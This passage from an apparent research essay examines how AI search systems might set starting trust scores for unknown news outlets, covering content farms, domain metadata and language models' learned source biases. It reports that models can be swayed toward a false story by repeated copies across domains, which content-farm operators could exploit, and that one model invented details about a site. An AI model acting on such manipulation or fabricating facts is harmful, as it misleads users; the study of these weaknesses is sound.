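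Publishers differ in wealth too. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has spent two years tracking machine-made news sites. According to La Región's *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026), he found that some operators run hundreds of domains and that several have earned millions through Google Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. A fee large enough to matter to those operators would be far more than a village newspaper could afford.

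Verifying who owns each site would also make whitewashing harder, since the system could carry an owner's record from one domain to the next. But it would exclude publishers who cannot safely give their names. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers and political dissidents, and an outlet reporting from a country that jails journalists has the same problem.

One proposed compromise is a pseudonym that its owner can't replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person, using encryption that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. Others never learn who the owner is, but they know the owner can't start again under another certified name. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without shutting out poor players.

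On the web, the scheme would need an intermediary that both AI companies and endangered publishers trust, and a way to stop people from renting out their certificates. Even established names can change hands. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered Content Mills* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that one company bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI content mills.

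### How many new sites are machine-made

Another argument for a low default is that many newcomers are content farms, sites that publish large amounts of machine-written text, usually to earn advertising money. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) gives the four criteria for NewsGuard's list of these sites: AI produces a substantial part of the content, there is strong evidence that people do not supervise it adequately, the site looks like the work of human journalists, and it does not clearly disclose that it isn't. Detection software flags candidates and analysts remove the false alarms, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

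The list had 49 sites in May 2023, 3,006 in March 2026 and 3,749 in June 2026. The true number is certainly higher, since Manach has found about 15,000 such sites in French alone. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that he began finding them in 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist.

To set a base rate, a designer needs to know what share of new sites are farms, which these totals don't show. NewsGuard's estimate for local news, in *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024), put the odds at better than even that a website claiming to cover local news is fake. Any such figure depends heavily on which genuine outlets are counted. Counting only daily newspapers gives a much higher share of fakes than also counting weeklies, radio stations and one-person sites.

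Studies of individual web pages do give shares, but of AI writing, not fakery. In the broadest, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by testing them on pages from before ChatGPT. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the domains with the fewest important links and 11.6% on those with the most, so AI text is more common among obscure sites.

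For pages in English only, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one of the same detectors on English pages from the same archive. It found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of pages in July 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The threefold gap shows how much these estimates depend on what researchers count as AI writing and how they correct for errors.

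AI-written text makes up a larger share of new material than of the web as a whole, because most existing pages are older than ChatGPT. Pew Research Center put the share at 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also cites *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026), which found that 35% of newly published websites contained text that AI had written or helped to write. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, reports that three detectors classed about half of the English articles published in early 2026 as mainly AI-written, a share that had barely changed in a year. Many articles mix human and machine writing, as Axios points out in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), so the dividing line is partly arbitrary.

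### From a count to a default

A new English-language site may therefore have a one-in-three chance of containing some AI text, but this is weak evidence about its accuracy. Many of the articles Manach found were translations or paraphrases of work by real journalists. A content farm that copies competent reporting could score well under a rule that counts only correctness, though this would be unfair to the reporters.

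Honest newspapers also use AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, mostly at small local outlets. If a designer lowered the default trust score in proportion to AI use, these outlets would lose trust for using a writing tool.

There are also far fewer people behind these sites than the number of domains suggests. La Región reports that fewer than 300 publishers created more than three-quarters of the sites Manach found, which works out to about forty sites each. Farms must therefore be much less common among new publishers than among new domains. A system that starts every new domain low gives honest newcomers a lower score because of sites created by a few hundred prolific operators.

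The base rate among pages that a system actually retrieves matters most, and it varies by channel. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google's search results or in ChatGPT. But by Manach's count, nearly a fifth of the thousand sites that Google Discover recommended most often in the summer of 2025 were publishing AI-generated pages.

Even a pessimistic base rate leads to a less severe default than some designers use. Suppose half of all new sites are farms whose claims are true half the time, and the other half are as accurate as the new outlet, which is right nine times in ten. The average accuracy is then 0.70, and a designer following Hume would start every new site at that score. The accuracies are assumptions, since the counts of machine-made sites do not measure them.

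Checking claims then separates the two groups quickly. Each correct claim multiplies the odds that a site is in the accurate group by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five correct claims in a row, the odds are about 19 to 1, and the site's expected accuracy is 0.88. If nine in ten new sites were farms, the starting value would be 0.54, and five correct claims would raise it to 0.77.

Starting new sites at or near zero would make sense as an estimate only if almost all of them were wrong almost all the time. Base rates better support a moderately low default that a few checks can change.

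### Obscurity as evidence

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would ask users which news sources to favour in the News Feed. The survey asked whether people knew a source and how much they trusted it, and Facebook planned to discard the trust ratings of anyone who did not recognise it. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said such people were "not even worth asking", according to Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018).

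In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested the idea in two experiments, with 1,010 and 970 participants. Participants said how familiar they were with each of 60 outlets and how much they trusted it. The outlets included mainstream media, hyperpartisan websites and sites that publish blatantly false stories.

When Pennycook and Rand gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, the crowd rated every mainstream outlet but one above every hyperpartisan or fake site in both experiments. The crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers excluded each outlet's ratings from people who did not know it, as Facebook intended to do, the crowd became much worse at telling good outlets from bad.

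Rand told MIT News that most people who know a fake news site like it, so a poll of them is mostly a poll of its fans. Everyone else distrusts the site because they haven't heard of it. In this sample, a site's obscurity was evidence that it was unreliable, and Facebook would have discarded that evidence.

How widely the result applies depends on the choice of outlets. The mainstream names came from lists of high-traffic news sites, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and none of the three groups consisted of careful but little-known outlets. Someone who distrusts every unfamiliar name on such a list will usually be right.

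How strongly this evidence counts against an outlet depends on how much more often bad outlets are unknown than good ones. Suppose that a typical reader has never heard of 95% of the bad outlets on a list and 20% of the good ones. Not recognising a name then multiplies the odds that the outlet is bad by 0.95/0.20, or nearly five. Across the whole web, the figures might be 99.9% and 99%, because nobody has heard of more than a tiny fraction of sites, good or bad. Not recognising a name would then raise the odds by less than 1%.

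Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that their method would make it hard for new or little-known outlets to gain prominence, even rigorous ones. Rand told Nieman Lab that counting everyone's ratings keeps out both good and bad sites, while counting only ratings from readers who know a site lets both in. Facebook could choose a weighting between the two, but he preferred to show people a random sample of an unfamiliar site's articles before they rated it. That would cost more, but people would judge the site by its work instead of its name.

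Accurate information can lose credibility under an unfamiliar name. In one experiment in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, participants gave an average trust rating of 3.41 to accurate search results shown under the names of their real sources. The next experiment attributed the same text to little-known sources, and the average fell to 2.81. The experiments used different participants, and the researchers warn against a formal comparison, but the drop fits what Pennycook and Rand found.

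### Readers avoid unknown outlets but believe them

Other experiments suggest that readers are less wary than this. *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022) reports five experiments in two surveys of 6,042 and 5,068 Americans. Participants first chose their preferred source from a short menu. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read an article under a familiar name, the same article under an unfamiliar name, or nothing. The familiar sources were *USA Today* and large newspapers from the participants' own states. The unfamiliar ones were partisan local websites, invented state newspapers and RT, a Russian state broadcaster that few participants knew.

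Participants chose a familiar source 35% of the time and an unfamiliar one 9% of the time. But once they had read an article, the familiarity of its source made almost no difference to how far it moved their opinions, which was 0.11 standard deviations for familiar sources and 0.10 for unfamiliar ones. Participants who had passed over the unfamiliar source on the menu were as easy to persuade as those who had chosen it.

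Inattention does not explain this, because 74% of those asked could name the source they had just read. The gap in trust was simply small, with participants rating the unfamiliar outlets 0.44 and the familiar ones 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Peterson and Allamong attribute the small gap partly to the long decline of trust in established media.

Peterson and Allamong think their results differ from Pennycook and Rand's because of the outlets' names. Their unknown outlets had names like "Texas Business Daily", whereas Pennycook and Rand's list included sites such as angrypatriotmovement.com. If so, some of the distrust that Pennycook and Rand measured was a reaction to the sites' names, and a fabricator can avoid it by choosing a duller name. In one of Peterson and Allamong's experiments, 35% of participants said they had heard of a newspaper that the researchers had invented.

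Peterson and Allamong found that people were protected from unknown outlets mainly because they seldom chose to read them. An AI system that searches on a user's behalf removes much of this protection, because it picks the sources itself. Its designer therefore has some reason to be careful about which unknown sites it relies on, since readers may not make up for a bad choice. The same results are encouraging for an honest new outlet, because they suggest that readers would take its reporting about as seriously as a famous newspaper's if the system showed it to them.

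## Guessing reliability from domain age, language, ownership and hosting

Giving every unknown source the same low default score penalises honest newcomers along with unreliable ones. To tell them apart sooner, a designer can vary the default using facts that are public on a site's first day, such as when its owner registered the domain, which company hosts it and what language it publishes in. A default that varies in this way is a metadata prior.

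To build a prior from features such as domain age, the designer collects sources that raters have already scored and starts each new source at the average of the rated sources that resemble it on those features. If rated sites less than a year old are right 70% of the time on average, and older ones 85%, a month-old site starts at 0.70. The formula for a designer following Hume also sets the prior's strength, using the variance within the group, so a group whose members are similarly reliable gets a stronger prior.

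Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups, many of which would contain no rated sites, so designers usually let a program choose the groups. A decision tree splits the rated sites with a series of questions, such as whether the domain is over three years old, until each branch holds only a few similar sites. A random forest builds many trees from different samples of the data and averages their predictions. The prediction for a new site is in effect an average of the ratings of sites on the same branches.

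### Domain age

Old sites may be more reliable partly because bad ones don't last. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, gathered 758 sites that met their definition of disinformation, and 575 of them had already gone offline or changed use. Readers have also had years to complain about an old site, and courts have had years to punish it.

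But a domain can be much younger than the newsroom behind it. In 2021 the Belarusian authorities blocked Tut.by, the country's most popular news site, and arrested some of its staff. Colleagues who had left the country started again as Zerkalo on a new domain, so a system that judged sources by domain age would have treated these experienced journalists as beginners.

Mazzeo, Rapisarda and Giuffrida (2021), in *Detection of fake news on CoViD-19 on Web Search Engines*, compared the domain ages of sites that published fake news and sites that published real news. They collected search results about the coronavirus, published between late January and late July 2020, and labelled them by hand. The median domain dated from 2011 among the 265 fake-news sites and from 2004 among the 1,865 real-news sites. The ranges overlapped heavily. Without the oldest and newest tenth of each group, the fake-news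 domains dated from 1998 to 2019 and the real-news domains from 1996 to 2017.

At least 187 of the real-news sites, a tenth of them, therefore had domains from 2017 or later. At most 132 of the fake-news sites could have been that new, since half of them dated from 2011 or earlier. So most of the newest sites in the collection published real news, even though fake-news sites were younger on average.

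A more recent dataset, *CRED-1*, seems to show that a domain's age is not a strong sign of misinformation. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) merged two lists of problem sites into 2,672 domains, which browser extensions can use to warn readers. They based their conclusion about age on the 2,325 domains for which they found registration dates, whose median age was 14 years.

The data can't support that conclusion, because only eight of the domains are labelled "reliable". That is too few for a comparison group, so we can't tell whether 14 years is young or old for a news site. If reliable sites had a median age of 25 years, age would be quite a good signal. The lists also favour old sites, because one dates from 2016 and any of its 825 entries that has kept its registration is now about nine years old or more.

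Despite their finding, Loth and colleagues reward age in their scoring formula. Half of the weight goes to the site's category, which counts as 0 for fake news, 0.5 for mixed reporting and 1 for reliable. Smaller weights go to an existing credibility score, the number of fact-checks against the site, its popularity and its age. The age term is

0.05 × min(1, age in years / 20)

A site that is 20 years old therefore scores 0.05 more than an otherwise identical site registered today. This small bonus also goes to most of the long-established misinformation sites in the dataset. However, Loth and colleagues advise treating any domain missing from their list as unknown rather than reliable.

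*FNDaaS* (Papadopoulos and Markatos, 2022) reports a far larger age gap. The median age was 6,197 days, or 17 years, for 1,183 real news sites and zero days for 637 fake ones. The zero median is hard to believe, because Media Bias/Fact Check had already found and reviewed all of these sites, and its ratings also supplied most of the domains in CRED-1. The software may have recorded an age of zero when a registration date was missing, though this is only a guess. Some national registries do not publish registration dates, so a system that made this mistake would treat every site under those registries as brand new.

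Google may use a site's age in its search engine. Thousands of its internal documents, leaked in May 2024, describe about 14,000 attributes. One of them, hostAge, is used "to sandbox fresh spam in serving time", as the trade publication Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google had repeatedly denied sandboxing new sites, which means holding them back from the results. The company confirmed the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information".

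The warning is reasonable because the documents list what Google stored but not how it calculated rankings, and the description of hostAge mentions new spam, not new sites in general. The leak is good evidence that Google at some point had a field for this purpose, but it doesn't show that an honest new newspaper ranks lower because of its age.

### Registrar, host and web address

Cheap infrastructure might indicate a throwaway site, since few people spend much on a domain they expect to abandon. Hounsel and colleagues found that disinformation sites were much more likely to have bought their domains from the low-cost registrars Namecheap and Enom, while genuine news sites more often used registrars that serve businesses, such as MarkMonitor. The disinformation sites also more often used mass-market hosting companies such as GoDaddy.

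Honest outlets with little money buy the same cheap hosting as malicious sites. Very cheap servers attract both legitimate and malicious customers, according to the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022). A village weekly that moved to an expensive host to improve its score would have less money for reporting.

Even an extreme movement uses mostly ordinary hosts. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) traced 324 sites promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory to 75 hosting companies. Three large firms, Automattic (the company behind WordPress blogs), Google and Cloudflare, hosted 150 of them. Only 11 used Vanwatech, a little-known provider that had taken on the message board 8kun after Cloudflare dropped it. Using Vanwatech may be strong evidence about a site, but a rule against it would have caught only 3% of this group. A rule against Google's hosting would catch more but would also penalize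 a huge number of innocent customers.

The ending of a web address, or top-level domain, is weak evidence of reliability unless a registry checks who applies for it. In the coronavirus data, 85% of the fake-news addresses and 73% of the real-news ones ended in .com, so a .com ending multiplies the odds of fake news by only 1.16. A .gov ending is much stronger evidence, since it appeared on 0.3% of the fake-news addresses and 4.6% of the real-news ones, but an independent newspaper can't register a .gov address. Hounsel and colleagues found that disinformation sites were much more likely to use newer endings such as .news. These endings also appeal to honest newcomers whose .com name is already taken.

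### Hidden owners

Every domain has an entry in a public registration database, but many registrars will keep the owner's name and address out of it. Attackers who spread malware through YouTube deliberately choose registrars that hide their details, according to *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025). Hidden registration was the ninth most useful of the 33 features that Hounsel and colleagues tried.

Journalists hide their details too, often because the police or a violent reader could use a published address to find them. Many other owners never chose to hide theirs, because registrars began redacting personal details by default after European privacy law tightened in 2018. Hounsel and colleagues identified hidden owners by searching for words including "redacted", so their program would probably have counted some of these owners.

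Some designers set such penalties by hand instead of fitting them to data. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates the web pages that AI systems cite, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Full marks for ownership require a physical address, a phone number, and clear information about leadership and funding. A site with only a contact form and a vague description gets 3, one with no ownership details gets 2, and one that seems to be deliberately hiding its owners gets 1. In the instructions, this is called the "Null = Penalty" rule.

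An outlet in exile that names its editors but not its street address could score at most 4, and one that protects everyone's identity could score at most 3. On a separate measure of authority, web addresses ending in .gov or .edu automatically receive 5, as do brands more than ten years old, while a small site with no history gets 3. Jin and colleagues chose measures that reflect what users trust and want to read, but a developer who tuned a search system to do well on this benchmark would steer it away from new and anonymous outlets, even accurate ones.

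### Language and ownership

In existing data, language is more likely to reflect which sites raters have examined than how reliable they are. One set of expert ratings that researchers use for this work covers 11,520 domains, largely in English, according to *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024). Language could still track reliability if, for example, courts and press councils are stricter in some countries than in others.

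A small language may have only a handful of rated sites, and their average score is then mostly due to chance. Statisticians correct for this by pulling the averages of small groups towards the overall average, using the same weighting that combines a single source's record with its default. Suppose all sites average 0.80, the three rated sites in one language average 0.50, and the overall average counts for as much as ten sites. A new outlet in that language then starts at 0.73.

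This adjustment accounts for the small number of sites but not for how the raters chose them. If they chose those three because of complaints, the low average reflects the complaints, and the new outlet loses 0.07 for sharing a language with those sites.

Ownership is probably the most useful feature when the owner has published before, because a system can look up how the owner's other sites performed. Fewer than 300 publishers created most of the machine-made French sites that Manach found, so a system with ownership data could recognise a large share of new content farms on their first day.

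Counting an owner's sites works less well. Papadopoulos and Markatos found no statistically significant difference between fake and real news sites in the number of sites under common ownership. In the work by Hounsel and colleagues, the second most important feature was the number of domains sharing a site's security certificate, the file that lets browsers connect to it securely. Large news companies often use one certificate for all their titles, so this feature favors sites that belong to a chain over independent outlets.

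### From the test set to live use

Hounsel and colleagues combined these clues to test whether a program could identify disinformation sites without analyzing their articles, which might make it possible to detect the sites before they published anything. Of the 33 features they used, 18 described the domain, nine the security certificate and six the hosting. The researchers trained a random forest on 551 disinformation sites, 553 genuine news sites and 555 other sites, using archived records for the many disinformation sites that had disappeared.

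For disinformation sites, the area under the curve was 0.95, meaning the program gives a randomly chosen disinformation site a higher score than a randomly chosen other site 95% of the time. The domain features contributed most to this result.

The researchers then ran the program on new data for five days, and it classified 1,326,151 websites. They checked 100 sites that the program had labelled as disinformation and that people had shared on Twitter. Five of the labels were right, a precision of 5%. With only 100 sites checked, the true precision could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

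A program can do well on the first measure and badly on the second because disinformation sites are rare. Take a test that catches 90% of bad sites (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of good ones (its specificity), and apply it to 10,000 sites:

| Share of sites that are bad | Bad sites flagged | Good sites flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 33% | 3,000 | 667 | 82% |
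| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The test is equally good in every row. When only 100 of the sites are bad, false alarms among the other 9,900 far outnumber the correct alarms. A third of the training sites were disinformation, as in the middle row. The test's precision would fall to 5% if about six sites in a thousand were bad, so the rarity of bad sites alone could explain the drop.

Hounsel and colleagues suggest two further causes. Disinformation sites may have changed since the training data was collected. The program may also have scored well partly by recognising dead websites, because all the news sites in the training data were still online but only about a third of the disinformation sites were.

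The table also shows how much an alarm should lower a site's default score. Suppose, as in the earlier example of content farms, that bad sites are right half the time and good ones nine times in ten. If 1% of sites are bad, an alarm raises the chance that a site is bad to 8%, which should lower its starting score only from 0.90 to 0.87. A designer who took the alarm as proof that the site is bad would start it at 0.50. If half of all new sites are bad, flagged sites should start at 0.54 and the rest at 0.86.

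### Newer tests

Papadopoulos and Markatos also ignored the text of articles. They trained a program on domain and hosting records and technical details of each site's front page, then tested it on 100 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had just rated. It flagged 19 as fake and was right about 14, or 74%. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 5%, because at least 22 of the 100 sites were fake, a much higher share than a system would encounter on the open web.

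Some of their features have little to do with journalism. The median front page size was 2.31 megabytes for real news sites and 1.03 for fake ones. An outlet that keeps its pages small for readers with slow connections would look more like a fake news site. The researchers raise the question of how such a system would treat newer or less stable outlets but consider it beyond the scope of their study.

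A larger test, *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025), shows how much a metadata prior improves on a single default when predicting experts' 0-to-1 credibility scores for news sites.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Give every site the average score | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Simple features, such as numbers of links | 0.145 | 0.630 |
| Text of the site's pages | 0.118 | 0.506 |
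| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

Simple features cut the average error by 13% but increased the largest error, so the estimate for at least one site would have been more accurate if every site had been given the same default. Reading the pages reduced both the average and the largest error.

Kondrup and colleagues dropped sites with fewer than three links, reasoning that people are less likely to look for them, so this test left out the outlets that most need a good default. Patterns in the links also went out of date quickly. In a related task, sorting sites into credible and not credible, a program that used only links was right 73% of the time in October 2024. On November's data, the same program was right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

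If text is this informative, a system could judge a newcomer by its articles and ignore the metadata. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) hid each site's name from a language model and had it check articles for false claims, propaganda, bias and misleading headlines. A decision tree then rated the site's credibility as low, medium or high. On 60 sites whose articles all appeared after the model's release, 30 of them entirely new, the ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 92% of the time. In a related experiment, page design and popularity added almost nothing, and all the analysed errors involved sites with fewer than eight articles.

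This is encouraging for new outlets in general, since they can publish eight articles in a few days, but less so for the new outlet in the running example. All the articles in the test were in English, and the program checked them against Google search results. The program can rate an article as only partly factual if it cannot verify some of the claims. The only newspaper to cover a council meeting could therefore lose points because no other coverage exists to confirm its report.

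### Which group does an outlet belong to?

Every metadata prior is based on a group the outlet belongs to, and every outlet belongs to many groups. A new outlet might be a month-old website, a local newspaper and a publication in a small language all at once. Among rated sites, month-old websites might average 0.65, local newspapers 0.88 and small-language publications 0.73. Even if all three averages are correct, they don't determine which one should be the outlet's starting score.

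Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866): any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the new outlet, that would be month-old local newspapers in its language, but there may be no rated examples. The rule then requires a broader class, and which one depends on the sites raters happen to have examined. A random forest chooses a class automatically, but the result still depends on the features and rated sites its designer gave it.

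Any estimate about a source with no record has to come from other sources. A new outlet's editors could fairly object that a metadata prior bases their starting score on what unrelated outlets have published. A defender of metadata priors can reply that a uniform default also judges the outlet by other sources, using a larger group.

I think the reply succeeds as a point about statistics, but it doesn't make all groups equally fair to use.

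An outlet stops being grouped with month-old sites as its domain ages. But it can't leave its language group without abandoning its readers, and disclosing its owners to leave the hidden-ownership group might put its staff in danger.

### Causes and companions

Some features, such as an owner who dictates coverage or a shortage of reporters, cause errors, while others only accompany unreliable reporting. To tell them apart, a designer can ask what would happen if one feature changed and everything else stayed the same. A newspaper that hired another reporter would probably get more right, while one that moved from GoDaddy to an expensive host would publish the same stories. Age is a mix of both, since newsrooms may learn from experience, but bad sites also close, which raises the average reliability of older sites without improving any of them.

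A feature can help predict reliability without causing it, as smoke is good evidence of fire. But publishers can change their features once they know that a system uses them. Hounsel and colleagues argue that this would be expensive, since a disinformation site would have to plan far ahead or buy an established domain, and pay for a better host and a longer registration. Honest outlets would face the same demands, however. Like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, these would keep out poor publishers and hardly affect rich ones. The company that turns struggling news sites into content mills already gets an old domain with each site it buys.

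The same feature can also mean different things in different places. A hidden owner may be suspicious in a country where journalists work safely, but hiding ownership may be ordinary prudence where the government jails them. Most of the sites that Hounsel and colleagues studied were in the United States, so a prior fitted to them would reflect American patterns that may not hold elsewhere.

### The case for using them anyway

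Before anyone has checked a new site's claims, metadata may be all a system has. It is easy to collect and doesn't depend on the language of the articles, which is useful because most labelled articles for training text-based detectors are in English. Kondrup and colleagues' results suggest that even simple features give a somewhat better first guess, on average, than giving every site the same default score.

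Metadata is more convincing when it contradicts what a site claims about itself. The fake site abcnews.com.co dates from 2016, and the real abcnews.com from 1995. The recent date is evidence of impersonation, which is much worse than being new. Hounsel and colleagues give the example of a new domain that sounds like a local newspaper but runs on servers overseas. A person could then investigate and find that no such newspaper exists. This check is essential because an exiled newspaper would fit the same description.

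Even a precision of 5% can be enough for choosing which sites people should examine. If six in a thousand sites are bad, reviewers who check the program's alarms will find bad ones about eight times as often as reviewers who pick sites at random. Hounsel and colleagues found that they could discard the false alarms quickly, and their short trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but if the system also lowered the site's score, the mistake would harm an honest outlet.

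A designer who uses metadata to set starting scores should keep the prior weak. In the CrediBench test, simple features reduced the average error by 13%, equivalent to explaining roughly a quarter of the variance between sites. If sources average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.3, that improvement raises the appropriate strength of the prior only from about 0.8 to 1.4 checked claims. At that strength, an honest outlet that started at 0.60 would reach 0.84 after two of its claims were checked and found correct.

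## What language models assume about sources they do not know

Even a carefully chosen default may not control how the system treats an unknown source, because a language model usually reads the retrieved pages and writes the answer. The model's training text included many pages that cite Reuters as an authority and others that mock the *National Enquirer*, so the model favours some sources before the scoring rule has counted any claims.

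This initial trust is a default that the model learned in training. It differs from a default prior such as Beta(1, 1), which someone chose, wrote down and can change. Nobody chose the learned default, and a designer can discover it only by testing the model. It may also shift without notice when the developer releases a new version.

A language model's learned default can override the default chosen for the scoring rule. Suppose the rule gives both the new outlet and the health ministry 0.50, and they publish different dates for the closure of the regional hospital. The system passes both pages to the model as equally trustworthy, and the model's learned default may then determine which date the reader sees.

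### Newspapers that don't exist

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured language models' learned defaults for sources the models could not have read about. They tested 13 open-weight models from four families on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Both tables in a pair described the same fictional person, building or event but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

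The researchers first gave the models each pair of tables without naming any sources. They then attributed each table to a source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They showed every pair in both orders because many models tend to pick the table in a certain position.

The sources were also fictional, and included newspapers, government bodies, private individuals and social media users. The newspapers had typical American names with made-up towns, such as the Melvidra News Press, and the government bodies had names like the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights.

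The test uses an invented newspaper, the Melvidra News Press, to show what a model assumes about a source it does not know. A model might favour a real newspaper because of what it had read about the paper's politics or record, or because it already knew the answer. Nobody has written about the Melvidra News Press, so any advantage it has must come from looking like a newspaper.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Across the models, government bodies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government bodies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users.

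All the models also tended to side with the more popular source. The researchers gave some newspapers a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and others 25,000 to 600,000, and gave social media users low or high follower counts. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models were not simply choosing the larger number.

On these results, the new outlet's name would probably place it above an anonymous user, but its small circulation would count against it. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the question, which would help the outlet on council news. A fabricator could get the same advantages by calling its site the Herald and inventing a circulation figure. Peterson and Allamong found that human readers also have little defence against a plausible newspaper name.

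The experiment was in English, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Schuster and colleagues also tested a version with the option "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the tables could settle the question, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order.

Schuster and colleagues don't argue that models should rank sources this way. They point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people can be more credible than an institution on some subjects.

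### Repetition can reverse the ranking

The preference for institutions was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from social media users, and all 13 models switched to the users' version. The average shift was 34 percentage points.

This could have been a reasonable response to a second witness, so the researchers tested the number of witnesses and the number of copies separately. When a single table appeared under both users' names, the models stayed with the government and shifted by only 6 points on average. When the same user's table appeared twice, the models again switched away from the government, shifting by 30 points. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, which added no new support.

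Content-farm operators with many domains, like those Manach tracked, can exploit this weakness by publishing the same false story on every domain. If the search retrieves several copies, the model may choose that story over a correct report from a source it would otherwise favour.

Removing duplicates before the model reads them would solve the problem in this experiment. It is harder on the web, where copies differ in wording and two similar reports may come from reporters who worked separately. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, combining training with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between government tables and tables with no source. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government tables.

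### Asking a model to rate a website

A designer might try to make the learned default explicit by asking a model to rate each source and using the rating as the starting score. Yang and Menczer tested how well this works in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025). They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. Each model was asked to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site.

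Within each company's range, the larger models were more likely to answer −1, and all the models did so more often for less popular sites. Smaller models rated more sites but made more mistakes. The researchers checked the responses for 200 sites by hand and found two common errors. Models sometimes rated a site they had failed to identify, and sometimes confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

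When the models gave ratings, they agreed only moderately with experts, with an average rank correlation of 0.50. The link-based scores that Burdisso and colleagues computed correlated at 0.80 with journalists' ratings, although on a different set of sites. The models agreed much more closely with one another, at 0.79. Averaging several models' ratings would therefore help less than averaging the same number of independent ratings, because the models share many of the same errors.

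Yang and Menczer found no clear relationship between a site's popularity and how accurately language models rated it. This is mildly encouraging for obscure outlets, since it suggests that when a model does rate one, the rating is about as accurate as one for a famous outlet. But the study covered only sites that experts had already rated and that were among the 5.5 million most popular. A month-old local paper would probably meet neither condition.

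Language models can also lack information about popular outlets. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) asked nine models about the country's 20 most popular outlets. The larger models often declined to rate them for lack of information, and the average correlation between the models' ratings and those of local experts was 0.45.

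Even a confident rating may not match how the model treats a source's claims. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables. A designer who wants to know a model's learned default should therefore test it on conflicting documents instead of relying on its answers about credibility.

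### Guessing from the name

Eldifrawi and colleagues collected 300 websites, 30 of which appeared only after the release of the models they tested. They asked two of these models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, to rate several sites the models had never encountered and explain the ratings.

Llama rated gooddaytemple.com low because it could find no information about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates the site low, so the answer was right, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to any honest new site. Gemma rated the site medium and, Eldifrawi and colleagues report, made up a description of it as a charity in Temple City, California, with a published address, a board and a four-star rating from a charity evaluator.

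In other cases the model based its rating on the web address. Llama rated witneygazette.com medium because it seemed to be a local news site with a narrow scope, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it high. Llama also rated migrationcenter.co.uk medium because the name suggested expertise in immigration, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates that site low.

These examples show that one model can apply several defaults to unknown sites, depending on what their names suggest, but there are too few examples to show how often each error occurs. A fixed default of 0.50 would at least be the same for every unknown site and visible to the designer.

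### What a famous name is worth

*Brand-as-Memory* measures how much credibility a news outlet loses by being unknown. The researchers showed screenshots of news articles to vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, and changed only the name at the top. They asked each model whether the page was a credible news source and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".

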